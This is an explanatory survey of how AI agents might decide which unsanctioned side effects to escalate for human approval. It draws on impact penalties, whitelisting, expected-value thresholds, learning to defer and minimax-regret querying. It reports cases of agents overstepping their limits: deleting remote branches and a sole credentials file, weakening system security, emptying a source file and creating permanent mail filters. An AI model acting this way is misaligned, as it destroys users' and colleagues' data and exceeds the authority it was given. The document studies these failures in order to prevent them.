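# Deciding which unfamiliar side effects an agent should escalate for approval

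## What is an unfamiliar side effect, and what does it mean to escalate one?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, such as a robot crossing a room or a language model running commands on a computer. A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that is not part of the goal its user gave it. Many side effects are trivial or even welcome, but some destroy things that nobody thought to mention. Researchers have looked for general ways to prevent these harmful side effects since at least 2016. One way is to have the agent ask a person before causing one. But an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work, so it needs a way to choose which effects to ask about.

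For example, in an incident at the AI company Anthropic, a user told Claude Code, its programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a common server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post, presents this as an action the product's newer permission system would block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

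Whether the deletion counts as a side effect depends on what the user meant, which the four-word instruction leaves unclear. The deletion is part of the task if the user wanted stale branches removed everywhere, but it is a side effect that affects colleagues if the user wanted to clean up only their own machine.

A sanctioned effect is a side effect of a kind the user has allowed, explicitly or by clear implication. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that may be unable to avoid running over ants when it works outdoors. Whoever sends the robot out accepts this, but does not accept its running over cats. An unfamiliar effect is neither sanctioned nor forbidden, because nobody has asked the user about effects of its kind or because the agent has no category for it. An agent escalates an effect when it pauses before causing it and asks a person,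 the reviewer, to approve or reject it.

Recent benchmarks put the boundary in symbols. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers 201 office tasks in email, calendars and support tickets, defines the unauthorised changes in a run $\tau$ as

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}),$$

where $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ the set the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ a small allowance for bookkeeping. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use a similar rule for programming agents and extend it to unauthorised reading of sensitive files. Both definitions concern permission and leave harm aside. The leftover set therefore mixes forbidden effects with unfamiliar ones, and the user would have been perfectly happy with some of the latter.

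An agent can therefore make two kinds of mistake. A missed escalation occurs when the agent causes an effect without asking and the user would have rejected it. A needless escalation occurs when the agent asks about an effect the user would have approved. An agent that always asks avoids every missed escalation but makes every possible needless one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, which suggests that most of the questions were needless, though some users had surely stopped reading the prompts before accepting them.

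By default, language-model agents tend to err by failing to escalate. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the user wants Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded, but the thread contains two messages from Alice with that subject. All eleven models, of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation, had system instructions to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous, yet they changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same "bias for action" in all 19 open-weight models tested, which typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The software around the model also affects how often agents overstep. Qu and colleagues found out-of-scope actions in 0.2–4.5% of runs with OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing, compared with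 5.4–27.7% with three more permissive products.

### Unknown permission and missing categories

An effect can be unfamiliar because the agent lacks a permission or because it lacks a concept, and these call for quite different remedies.

A side effect can be unfamiliar because nobody has told the agent whether it is permitted. Planning researchers describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of a box or whether a door is open. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes that a safe agent should change only the features its user has explicitly permitted, and may query the user about others. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a switch when every route disturbs a carpet, a box or a door. The robot asks, "Can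 I move box b1 away?" It can represent the box, predict that the box will move, and has a record that nobody has said whether boxes may be moved. This makes a question fairly easy to form, and the remaining difficulty is choosing which one to ask.

An agent won't ask about a side effect that its model has no category for. Suppose an agent tracks objects by type and watches for changes from one type to another. If it passes a strong magnet over a hard drive, it registers a hard drive before and after, and misses that the data is gone. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a driverless car that drives fast through standing water and drenches pedestrians. The car's model covers travel time and traffic rules but not splashing, so nothing prompts it to ask a reviewer, who would object at once.

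Some cases fall in between. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without any indication that scratches are unwelcome. An agent's categories can also be too coarse. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user asks for a casual tidy-up of a folder holding some rubbish, some project files and an old-looking file called .env.old, which is the only copy of the passwords to a production system. Claude Code deleted everything. A language model has concepts for passwords and backups, but an agent that classes .env.old as an "old file" will treat deleting it as part of the job. Coarse categories make unfamiliar effects look approved, and this is probably the more common danger for software agents, whose vocabulary is much wider than a planning robot's.

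### Why a strange situation is the wrong alarm

One obvious rule is for the agent to ask whenever the situation looks odd. In machine learning, odd inputs are called out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the data on which a model was trained or calibrated. A cleaning robot trained in an office receives out-of-distribution data when it is moved to a factory floor, and there is good reason for it to be careful.

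But an unfamiliar situation can have a harmless outcome. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe how driverless cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The birds were an unusual obstacle, but edging forward would only have startled them into moving. The developers later added that knowledge to the software.

The opposite failure does more damage. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave computer-using agents ordinary requests with slight changes of wording. One agent, asked to set up an account with limited privileges, switched on password logins for the whole machine, which weakened the security that the restricted account was meant to provide. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler example. The user asks for a script that appends one text file to another and can run repeatedly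 without adding the same lines twice. The agent meets that condition by emptying the source file. Agents in this benchmark, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of tasks but only 37% without the designated harm. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which an earlier agent had already succeeded and done harm, so the 37% figure doesn't estimate everyday risk, but it shows how much damage can follow from requests that seem harmless.

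The type of action does not settle the question either. Permission systems commonly treat reading as safe and allow it, but *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", in which reading something prevents the agent from making a change it still needs to make, and the effect cannot be undone within the task. The effects of a familiar action may also outlast its purpose. In *ClawsBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a one-time mailbox cleanup and created more than 23 permanent mail filters.

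An agent needs to check outcome novelty, meaning how much an action's predicted result differs from past experience. Checking for unusual inputs is not enough, even when a careful look at the input, such as the state of the files or the calendar, would reveal the danger. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models acted on ambiguous requests without asking in 10.6% of runs when the target stood alone, and in 76.1% when it belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or a set of linked tickets. A recurring meeting is ordinary, so a detector of odd inputs would not flag it.

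### The tools for predicting an outcome

Most of the theory describes prediction with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. At each step the world is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. A transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that the next state will be $s'$, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Planning means searching for a policy with the most reward or the least cost. In the branch incident, the state includes which branches exist and who still works on them, and the action is the delete command.

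Real agents rarely have the true transition function, so they predict the results of their actions with a learned substitute called a world model. An agent can't anticipate outcomes that its model omits. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a pavement that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Planners often drop some outcomes to save computing time. A planner that drops sliding won't predict that the robot could end up in the street, and will have no plan for when it does.

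Whether the robot slides is inherently random, and measuring the risk more carefully will not make the pavement less slippery. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce it. For example, an agent may not know whether a colleague still needs a branch, but one message can settle that. Asking people is most useful for this kind of uncertainty.

Reversibility, finally, is about whether a mistake can be repaired. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat it as a matter of reachability. Starting from state $x$, the reachability of state $y$ is

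$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} P(N_{\pi}(x; y) < \infty),$$

the highest probability, over all policies $\pi$, of ever getting to $y$, where $N_\pi$ counts the steps it takes. If the agent has no route back to the earlier state, the effect is irreversible for that agent. The last three words matter. A robot that marks a wall may be unable to repaint it, while its owner can. An agent can also learn reversibility from data, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, by studying the order in which observations tend to occur.

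### Penalising, listing and refusing

The modern form of the problem dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and no designer can list every possible disruption. An objective that mentions only the box implicitly gives no weight to anything else, so the agent will accept large damage for a tiny gain in speed. The paper notes a similarity to the frame problem, an older puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged. Instructions in ordinary language have not removed the difficulty. Jones and colleagues observe that an instruction guaranteed to match the user's intent would have to list every relevant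 constraint, and nobody would bother to write it.

One response is to penalise change in general. The agent then maximises

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. The choice of baseline causes trouble. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because a meal someone has eaten is an irreversible change. With "what would have happened had the agent done nothing" as baseline, an agent that earns reward for rescuing a vase from a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and projecting the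 consequences forward, removed both behaviours in these small worlds when the team paired it with a suitable measure of change.

Even a well-behaved penalty doesn't account for what people want. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs for an omelette are both irreversible, so only the balance between $\beta$ and the task reward can lead an agent to avoid one and do the other. A penalty on deletions would discourage deleting a dead branch as much as deleting a colleague's current work.

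Whitelisting reverses the default by permitting a few listed effects and penalising all others. *Worrying about the Vase* (TurnTrout, June 2018) describes an agent that keeps a probability distribution over the class of each object around it. When its actions shift probability from one class to another, such as from "vase" to "broken vase", it receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless that change is on the list. Across 100 randomly generated grid worlds with reasonable sensor noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. The whitelisting agent had a large advantage because it was given the object classes in advance.

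Whitelisting is rigid. TurnTrout argued that an incomplete list "means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". The first half is right, but the second holds only for effects that the categories can express, and the magnet and hard drive example from the same post is an exception. The categories may also shift. An agent that comes to see a floor as a collection of separate tiles may no longer count removing one as damage. A whitelisting agent also tends to stop other people from causing unlisted changes. One reader in the discussion under *Worrying about the Vase* considered this tendency, known as "clinginess", the most damning of the flaws.

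Lists are still used in practice. The default rules of Claude Code's auto mode, which the programmer Simon Willison has excerpted, let the agent install software packages that the project already declares, but this permission doesn't cover packages the agent chooses itself. The rules also list deleting remote branches as an action to block.

Refusing unfamiliar side effects is the simplest policy, but it leaves the most tasks undone. The robot that must disturb a carpet, a box or a door to reach its switch will never reach it. Some goals can't be achieved without side effects. Another reader of the whitelisting post gave "make money" as an example, and argued that an agent would need a detailed model of its user's values to pursue such a goal safely, which would make a separate remedy for side effects redundant. TurnTrout replied that nobody can be sure an agent has that model, and that a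 second line of defence is worth having.

An agent can learn the values it is missing gradually by asking for approval. TurnTrout suggested that when one change missing from the agent's list of allowed changes blocks many otherwise good plans, the agent could ask to add it. The agent should be indifferent to the answer so that it has no motive to manipulate the reviewer. Slides from a talk published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) raised the possibility that agents might learn to avoid side effects through human involvement alone, with no measure of impact. But each request adds to the reviewer's work. Anthropic built auto mode because constant prompts led to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) announced that by August 2026, Claude Code's default was to let a classifier judge each action instead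 of asking the user to approve every command.

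## When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent that expects a doubtful side effect can act anyway, ask a reviewer, or abstain and lose the action's benefit. The best choice depends on how likely the effect is to be unacceptable, how much damage it would do, and how often the reviewer would notice. The calculation below weighs these factors. It is not taken from a published study, and its numbers are illustrative.

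### Acting, asking and abstaining

Let $p$ be the chance that the effect is unacceptable to the user, $L$ the loss if it is, $B$ the benefit of the action if the effect is acceptable, and $c$ the cost of asking, which is mostly the reviewer's time. Let $q$ be the chance that the reviewer catches an unacceptable effect, and suppose for now that the reviewer never rejects an acceptable one. Abstaining is worth 0. The expected values of the other two options are

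$$\text{act} = (1-p)B - pL, \qquad \text{ask} = (1-p)B - p(1-q)L - c.$$

Asking beats acting when $pqL > c$, that is, when the loss the reviewer can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the question. Asking beats abstaining when $(1-p)B - p(1-q)L > c$. Solving both for $p$ gives the range in which asking is best:

$$\frac{c}{qL} < p < \frac{B-c}{B+(1-q)L}.$$

Below this range the agent should act, and above it the agent should abstain. Suppose a deletion would save the user 10 minutes, take a reviewer 1 minute to check, and take 1,000 minutes (about two working days) to repair if it were wrong. Then $B=10$, $c=1$ and $L=1000$.

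| Reviewer's catch rate $q$ | Asking is best for $p$ from | up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| 0.136 | 0.74% | 1.03% |

The upper limit depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches bad effects. With a perfect reviewer, it is worth asking even about effects that are probably unacceptable, because no bad one will get through. If the reviewer misses one bad effect in ten, the limit falls from 90% to 8.2%. The last row uses the rate at which people caught harmful requests in one experiment, and the range where asking is the best option almost disappears. When the catch rate $q$ is below $c(B+L)/(BL)$, which is about 10% here, asking is never the best option.

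Suppose $p$ is 3%. Asking is worth 5.7 minutes if the reviewer catches 90% of bad effects, but −17.2 minutes if the reviewer catches only 13.6%, so in the second case the agent should abstain. Approval from the inattentive reviewer lowers the chance that the effect is unacceptable only from 3% to 2.6%, and acting is worse than abstaining whenever that chance is above 0.99%. An inattentive reviewer therefore makes abstaining the better choice for most doubtful effects, however little time the question takes.

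Reviewers also reject some effects they should approve. If the reviewer with the 90% catch rate wrongly refuses one acceptable effect in ten, each question loses about 1 minute of expected benefit, on top of the minute it takes to answer. The range in which asking is worthwhile then narrows to effects with between a 0.22% and 7.3% chance of being unacceptable.

### Chow's rule and the fallible expert

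Part of this calculation appears in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject an input instead of labelling it. If a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of $c$, then using the most probable label, with probability $m$, has an expected loss of $1-m$. The system should therefore reject the input when $m \le 1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with $c=0.2$, where the system assigns a label only if one class has a probability above 0.8.

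Setting $L=B=1$ and $q=1$ in the calculation above gives the range $c<p<1-c$, which is Chow's rule for two classes. The rule therefore assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that rejection carries a fixed penalty with no further risk.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) dropped the assumption that all errors are equally bad and made asking a separate option. His program LookOut scanned a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, depending on which had the highest expected utility. The thresholds varied with the circumstances. LookOut needed a higher probability before acting when the user was concentrating on other work, for example, because an unwanted action would be more disruptive. But the model has no separate term for a user who gives the wrong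 answer.

Learning to defer, an approach that Madras and colleagues introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), takes the human's errors into account. The system learns both to classify and to decide when to hand a case to an expert. In the notation of Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, it should defer on input $x$ when

$$P(m = y \mid x) \ge \max_{k} P(y = k \mid x),$$

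where $y$ is the true label and $m$ the expert's answer. In other words, the system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as its own best guess. A case that confuses the machine may confuse the expert even more, and then deferring makes things worse. This rule is hard to train directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a workable substitute, which adds "defer" as an extra class and rewards the system for choosing it on examples the expert got right.

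The expert's reliability also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Their system uses the expert's recent record to decide when to defer to the expert. On an image-labelling task with simulated experts, it raised the combined accuracy of expert and machine from 90.4% to 93.7% when the expert's accuracy fell sharply, but by less than 1 point when the expert was steadier. The system measures the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered.

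Questions themselves can cause the decline. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated experts whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled. It rises briefly as they warm up, then falls. Each deferral adds one to the count, so the system has to plan a whole session under a budget instead of judging each case alone. In the calculation, a question now lowers $q$ for every later question, in addition to taking a minute to answer.

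These systems give more cases to the machine when the expert tires, because a classifier has to produce some label. That lesson doesn't carry over to side effects, because an agent with a tired reviewer can also leave the action undone. This is usually the better response when a mistake would do a hundred times as much harm as success would do good.

### When an answer informs later decisions

An agent may be able to apply a reviewer's answer about one abandoned branch to the next ten as well. Active learning is the study of which examples a model should ask people to label to learn the most from a few answers.

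Reusing an answer can make much smaller risks worth asking about. Suppose $p$ is 0.05% in the deletion example and the reviewer catches 90% of bad effects. One question prevents an expected loss of 0.45 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes to ask and answer. If the same kind of deletion will come up eleven times and one answer covers them all, the question prevents an expected loss of 4.95 minutes. The lowest $p$ worth asking about falls from 0.11% to 0.01%. This holds only if the eleven deletions are either all acceptable or all unacceptable.

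The simplest method in active learning is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the model is least sure how to label. With two classes, these are the ones with a predicted probability closest to 50%. This is a poor guide to escalation when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In the deletion example, with a 90% catch rate, the agent should abstain rather than ask if an effect has a 50% chance of being unacceptable. Asking has the greatest immediate benefit when $p$ is about 1%, where acting and abstaining are equally good options.

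Value of information, a concept from decision theory, measures a question by its effect on the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for language-model agents as

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_{y} P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

where $b$ is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, $b_y$ its belief after hearing answer $y$, and $V$ the expected value of the best action under a given belief. The agent asks when this exceeds the cost of the question. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the question is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is of the reply.

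To apply the formula, Dong and colleagues prompted a model to assign probabilities to what the user might want, simulate the likely answers to each question, and revise the probabilities after each answer. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96. A method with accurate probabilities would have asked nothing and scored 0, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would reveal.

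Newer models are not much better at picking useful questions when nobody gives them such a formula. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which a simulated human operator, modelled on recorded human replies, knows facts missing from the agent's records. Some facts change the best plan, such as one vehicle having to return by 10:00. Others sound just as important but make no difference, such as another vehicle having to return by 10:40. The three models that asked questions regularly, including GPT-6.1 Sol, uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that only sounded important. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, on one set of large tasks, it learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. These facts concern logistics rather than permission, but an agent choosing which side effects to ask about must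 also judge which answers would change what it should do.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, used active learning to find out what a user values. In their example, Alice is training an agent to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Once she has told the agent about price and stopovers, it picks the right flight in training, so she never thinks to mention overnight flights, and later it buys one. The remedy is to keep a probability for each reward function Alice might have, and to ask her to choose among a few candidates. The agent picks the set of candidates $Q$ that maximises

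$$H[w \mid Q, D] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\, H[w \mid Q, r^*],$$

where $w$ is her answer, $D$ her earlier answers, $r^*$ her true reward function, and $H$ entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what she will answer. The second subtracts the part that would remain even if the agent knew her preferences, because people answer somewhat inconsistently. In the example, one candidate would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, which reveals the dislike she forgot to mention.

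In tests with simulated users, queries chosen this way led to substantially better decisions in new environments than random queries did. But the method can't learn how much a user cares about a feature absent from the training environment. If no training flight had been overnight, no comparison could have revealed Alice's dislike of overnight flights. The formula also rewards learning about any preference, even one that will never affect a decision, whereas a value-of-information calculation would assign no value to learning about such a preference.

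### Why the strangest cases can waste a budget

An agent that can ask only a limited number of questions may not do best by spending them on the strangest effects, even though it has the least information about those. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods for selecting examples in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than picking examples at random, and sometimes did worse.

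The cause was groups of examples that the models could not learn from. Some questions required reading text in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. These hard examples made up 25–30% of the data. The models stayed uncertain about them no matter how many labels they received, so the selection methods kept choosing them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these hard examples, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection.

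An agent that asks about whatever looks strangest could make the same mistake and use up its questions on one-off oddities whose answers don't help with later cases. But in active learning, a label is wasted if it doesn't improve the model, while a reviewer who stops a harmful deletion prevents harm even if the agent learns nothing from it. The finding is therefore a reason not to count on future benefits when asking about a strange effect, but not a reason to let the effect go ahead without asking.

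Recent results are mixed. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested models that predict the formation energy of chemical compounds. When the test compounds contained fluorine and were strongly out-of-distribution, no method of estimating uncertainty led to better choices than random selection, even after calibration. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with a method that selects first by uncertainty, using modern language models learning from human preferences, and found that random selection was hard to beat.

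Uncertainty alone looks like a weak basis for choosing questions, especially on data unlike anything the model has seen. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat fixed ways of collecting preference data with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Their two new methods favour pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality, rather than the cases where the model is most uncertain. *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026) includes examples of moderate uncertainty because the most uncertain ones may be outliers.

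### When the agent knows neither the chance nor the loss

The calculation depends on $p$ and $L$, which are hardest to estimate for the very effects it is meant to handle. Chow's rule has the same problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice and that the costs are usually unknown too.

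Errors in $p$ matter less than this suggests if the reviewer is good. The agent only needs to know which side of a threshold $p$ falls on. With a 90% catch rate, the highest $p$ at which the agent should ask is 74 times the lowest, so an agent that estimates $p$ at 1% is right to ask even if the true figure is 0.2% or 8%. With a 13.6% catch rate, the highest is only 1.4 times the lowest, and no agent can judge the risk of an unfamiliar effect that precisely.

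The estimates may also be biased. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on searching for rare documents, warns that an unrepresentative set of starting examples can distort a classifier's probabilities. An agent that learns $p$ from past approvals has this problem. Its record contains few rejections, and some of the approvals came from reviewers who weren't paying attention, so it will tend to underestimate the risk. Dong and colleagues found their models' probabilities less reliable for medical diagnosis, where mistakes do more harm, than for guessing animals.

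Errors in the loss $L$ do more damage. With $p$ still at 1% and the catch rate at 90%, the agent should act if the loss is 100, ask if it is 1,000, and abstain if it is 10,000. A language model estimating the harm from deleting an unfamiliar file could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. One alternative is to let users set the thresholds themselves, as LookOut did. But as Horvitz noted, a threshold set by hand still implies some judgement about how bad each outcome would be, and a user who has never considered a kind of effect has no such judgement to give.

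An agent with no category for an effect is even worse off. A driverless car with no concept of splashing pedestrians effectively sets $p$ to zero, so by the calculation it should drive on, whatever the values of $L$ and $q$.

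## Which unsanctioned effects should the agent ask about first?

An agent that can't estimate how likely a side effect is to be unacceptable, or how much damage it would do, can still act safely by treating every effect that nobody has approved as forbidden. However, this can leave it with a slower plan or no plan at all. The agent should therefore ask about effects when the answer could lead to a better plan. It can identify these by planning before it changes anything.

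In 2018, Zhang and colleagues worked out how an agent that already has one safe plan should choose which effects to ask about first when looking for a better plan. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch past a carpet, some boxes and some doors. Their 2020 paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with an agent that has no safe plan yet.

### Free, locked and unknown features

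In both papers the agent has a list of the world's features and sorts them into three groups. It knows it may change free features, such as its own location, and must never change locked features, such as a priceless vase the user has mentioned. The rest are unknown, meaning that the user considers each one either free or locked but the agent hasn't been told which. Until the user says otherwise, the agent treats unknown features as locked.

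This rule corresponds to an unlimited loss $L$ in the earlier calculation, because no benefit justifies changing an unknown feature without permission. It resembles whitelisting, except that the agent works out in advance which additions to its list would help.

To find the best plan that obeys the rule, the agent solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. These quantities are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent will be in state $s$ and take action $a$, with later visits counting for less according to a discount factor $\gamma$. The agent chooses $x$ to maximise its total reward,

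$$\max_{x} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

subject to two constraints:

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s,a,s') + \mathbf{1}[s'=s_0] \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{if } s \text{ differs from } s_0 \text{ in any locked or unknown feature.}$$

The equation for $s'$ means that the agent can be in a state only as often as it arrives there, plus once if it starts there. The condition $x(s,a)=0$ rules out every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its value in the starting state $s_0$. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total occupancy.

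This condition is so strict that a robot can't open an unknown door, go through and close it again, because the door is briefly in a changed state. The 2018 paper therefore suggests a further category, "revertible", for features the agent may change if it restores them by the end. The agent can then make a milder request, such as to open a door on condition that it closes it afterwards.

### The features a better plan would change

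The robot starts in the bottom left corner of a floor plan and has to turn off the switch as fast as it safely can. Seven features are unknown: a clean carpet, three boxes (b1 to b3) and three doors (d1 to d3). Door d1 is open and the others are closed. The user would know whether the boxes hold something fragile, but the robot does not.

Seven features, each either free or locked, allow 128 combinations, but in this example the robot needs to solve only five planning problems. It first assumes that none of the unknown features is locked, finds the fastest route, and notes which features that route would change. It then assumes that some of those features are locked and plans again, repeating this until no new features turn up.

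| Supposed locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | across the carpet | carpet |
| carpet | through d1, past b1, through d2 | b1, d2 |
| carpet, b1 | through d1, past b2, through d2 | b2, d2 |
| carpet, b1, b2 | through d1, around all the boxes, through d2 | d2 |
| carpet, d2 | none | – |

Zhang and colleagues call each of these routes a dominating policy, a plan that would be the best safe one under some possible set of answers. The relevant features are the ones that dominating policies change, here the carpet, b1, b2 and d2. Box b3 and door d3 are missing from the last column because the best plan leaves them alone however the user answers, so asking about either would have no value of information. The agent doesn't need to ask about door d1 either, because it is already open.

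Four relevant features have 16 subsets, but the robot can skip 11 of them by reusing earlier results. For example, the best route with only the carpet locked doesn't touch b2, so it is still the best route when the carpet and b2 are both locked. The paper proves that this procedure finds every dominating policy. Its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of relevant features, which may be much smaller than the number of unknown ones.

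The routes also show which questions depend on the answers to others. The boxes matter only if the robot may open d2. If the user forbids the carpet but allows d2, the robot has a safe plan, though it is the slowest of the four. Asking about the boxes as well would then only help the robot find a faster route.

### Choosing a few features to ask about

In the 2018 paper, the agent can interrupt the user once, with a question about at most $k$ features, and the user answers separately for each. With $k=2$, the robot might ask whether it may move box 1 and whether it may move box 2, and the user might allow only box 1. The agent has no probabilities for the answers, so it can't pick the question with the highest expected benefit.

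It uses minimax regret instead. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) had applied this criterion to planning when the user has only partly specified the rewards. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best alternative, and the agent picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Regan and Boutilier prefer this to the more common maximin rule, which maximises the worst-case value and tends to produce overcautious plans. Maximin would be useless for choosing questions about side effects, because the worst case for any question is that the user refuses everything and the agent is left with the plan it already had. All questions would therefore look equally bad.

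Let $u(Q, C)$ be the value of the agent's best safe plan after it has asked about the features in $Q$, when the features the user would allow are those in $C$. The agent learns only about the features it asked about, so it can add only those in both $Q$ and $C$ to its free features. The maximum regret of a question is

$$\mathrm{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\, C} \left[\, u(Q', C) - u(Q, C) \,\right],$$

where $Q'$ is any other question about $k$ relevant features. The agent asks the $Q$ with the smallest $\mathrm{MR}(Q)$.

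Suppose a robot can cross carpets c1 and c2 at no cost, cross c1 and detour around c2 at a cost of 1, cross only c3 at a cost of 10, or avoid all the carpets at a cost of 20. It may ask about two carpets.

| Carpets asked about | Worst case | Cost paid | Cost after a better question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2 | c1 locked, c3 free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| c1, c3 | c1 and c2 free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
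| c2, c3 | c1 and c2 free, c3 locked | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A greedy agent asks about c1 and c2 because together they allow the best route. But if the user refuses c1, permission for c2 is useless. Asking about c1 and c3 covers two separate routes and has a maximum regret of only 1. Slides by Zhang and colleagues include a similar puzzle with the same regrets, 10 for the greedy question and 1 for the minimax-regret question.

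Evaluating every possible question soon becomes slow, so the algorithm prunes the search. Evaluating a question identifies the route the agent would most regret missing. Another question can do better only if it asks about a feature of that route that the evaluated question left out, so the algorithm discards any question that doesn't. It also builds its pool of candidate features gradually, adding the features of each regretted route until questions drawn from the pool lead to no new ones. If a robot can reach the switch over any one of 100 carpets, each slower than the last, and may ask about two, the algorithm chooses the fastest two and ignores 97 of the others.

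Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 trials on a 6 by 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot moved north, east or northeast from the bottom left corner to a switch at the top right. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while each bare cell had a random penalty between 0 and 1. The left column and the top row never had carpets, so there was always a safe path.

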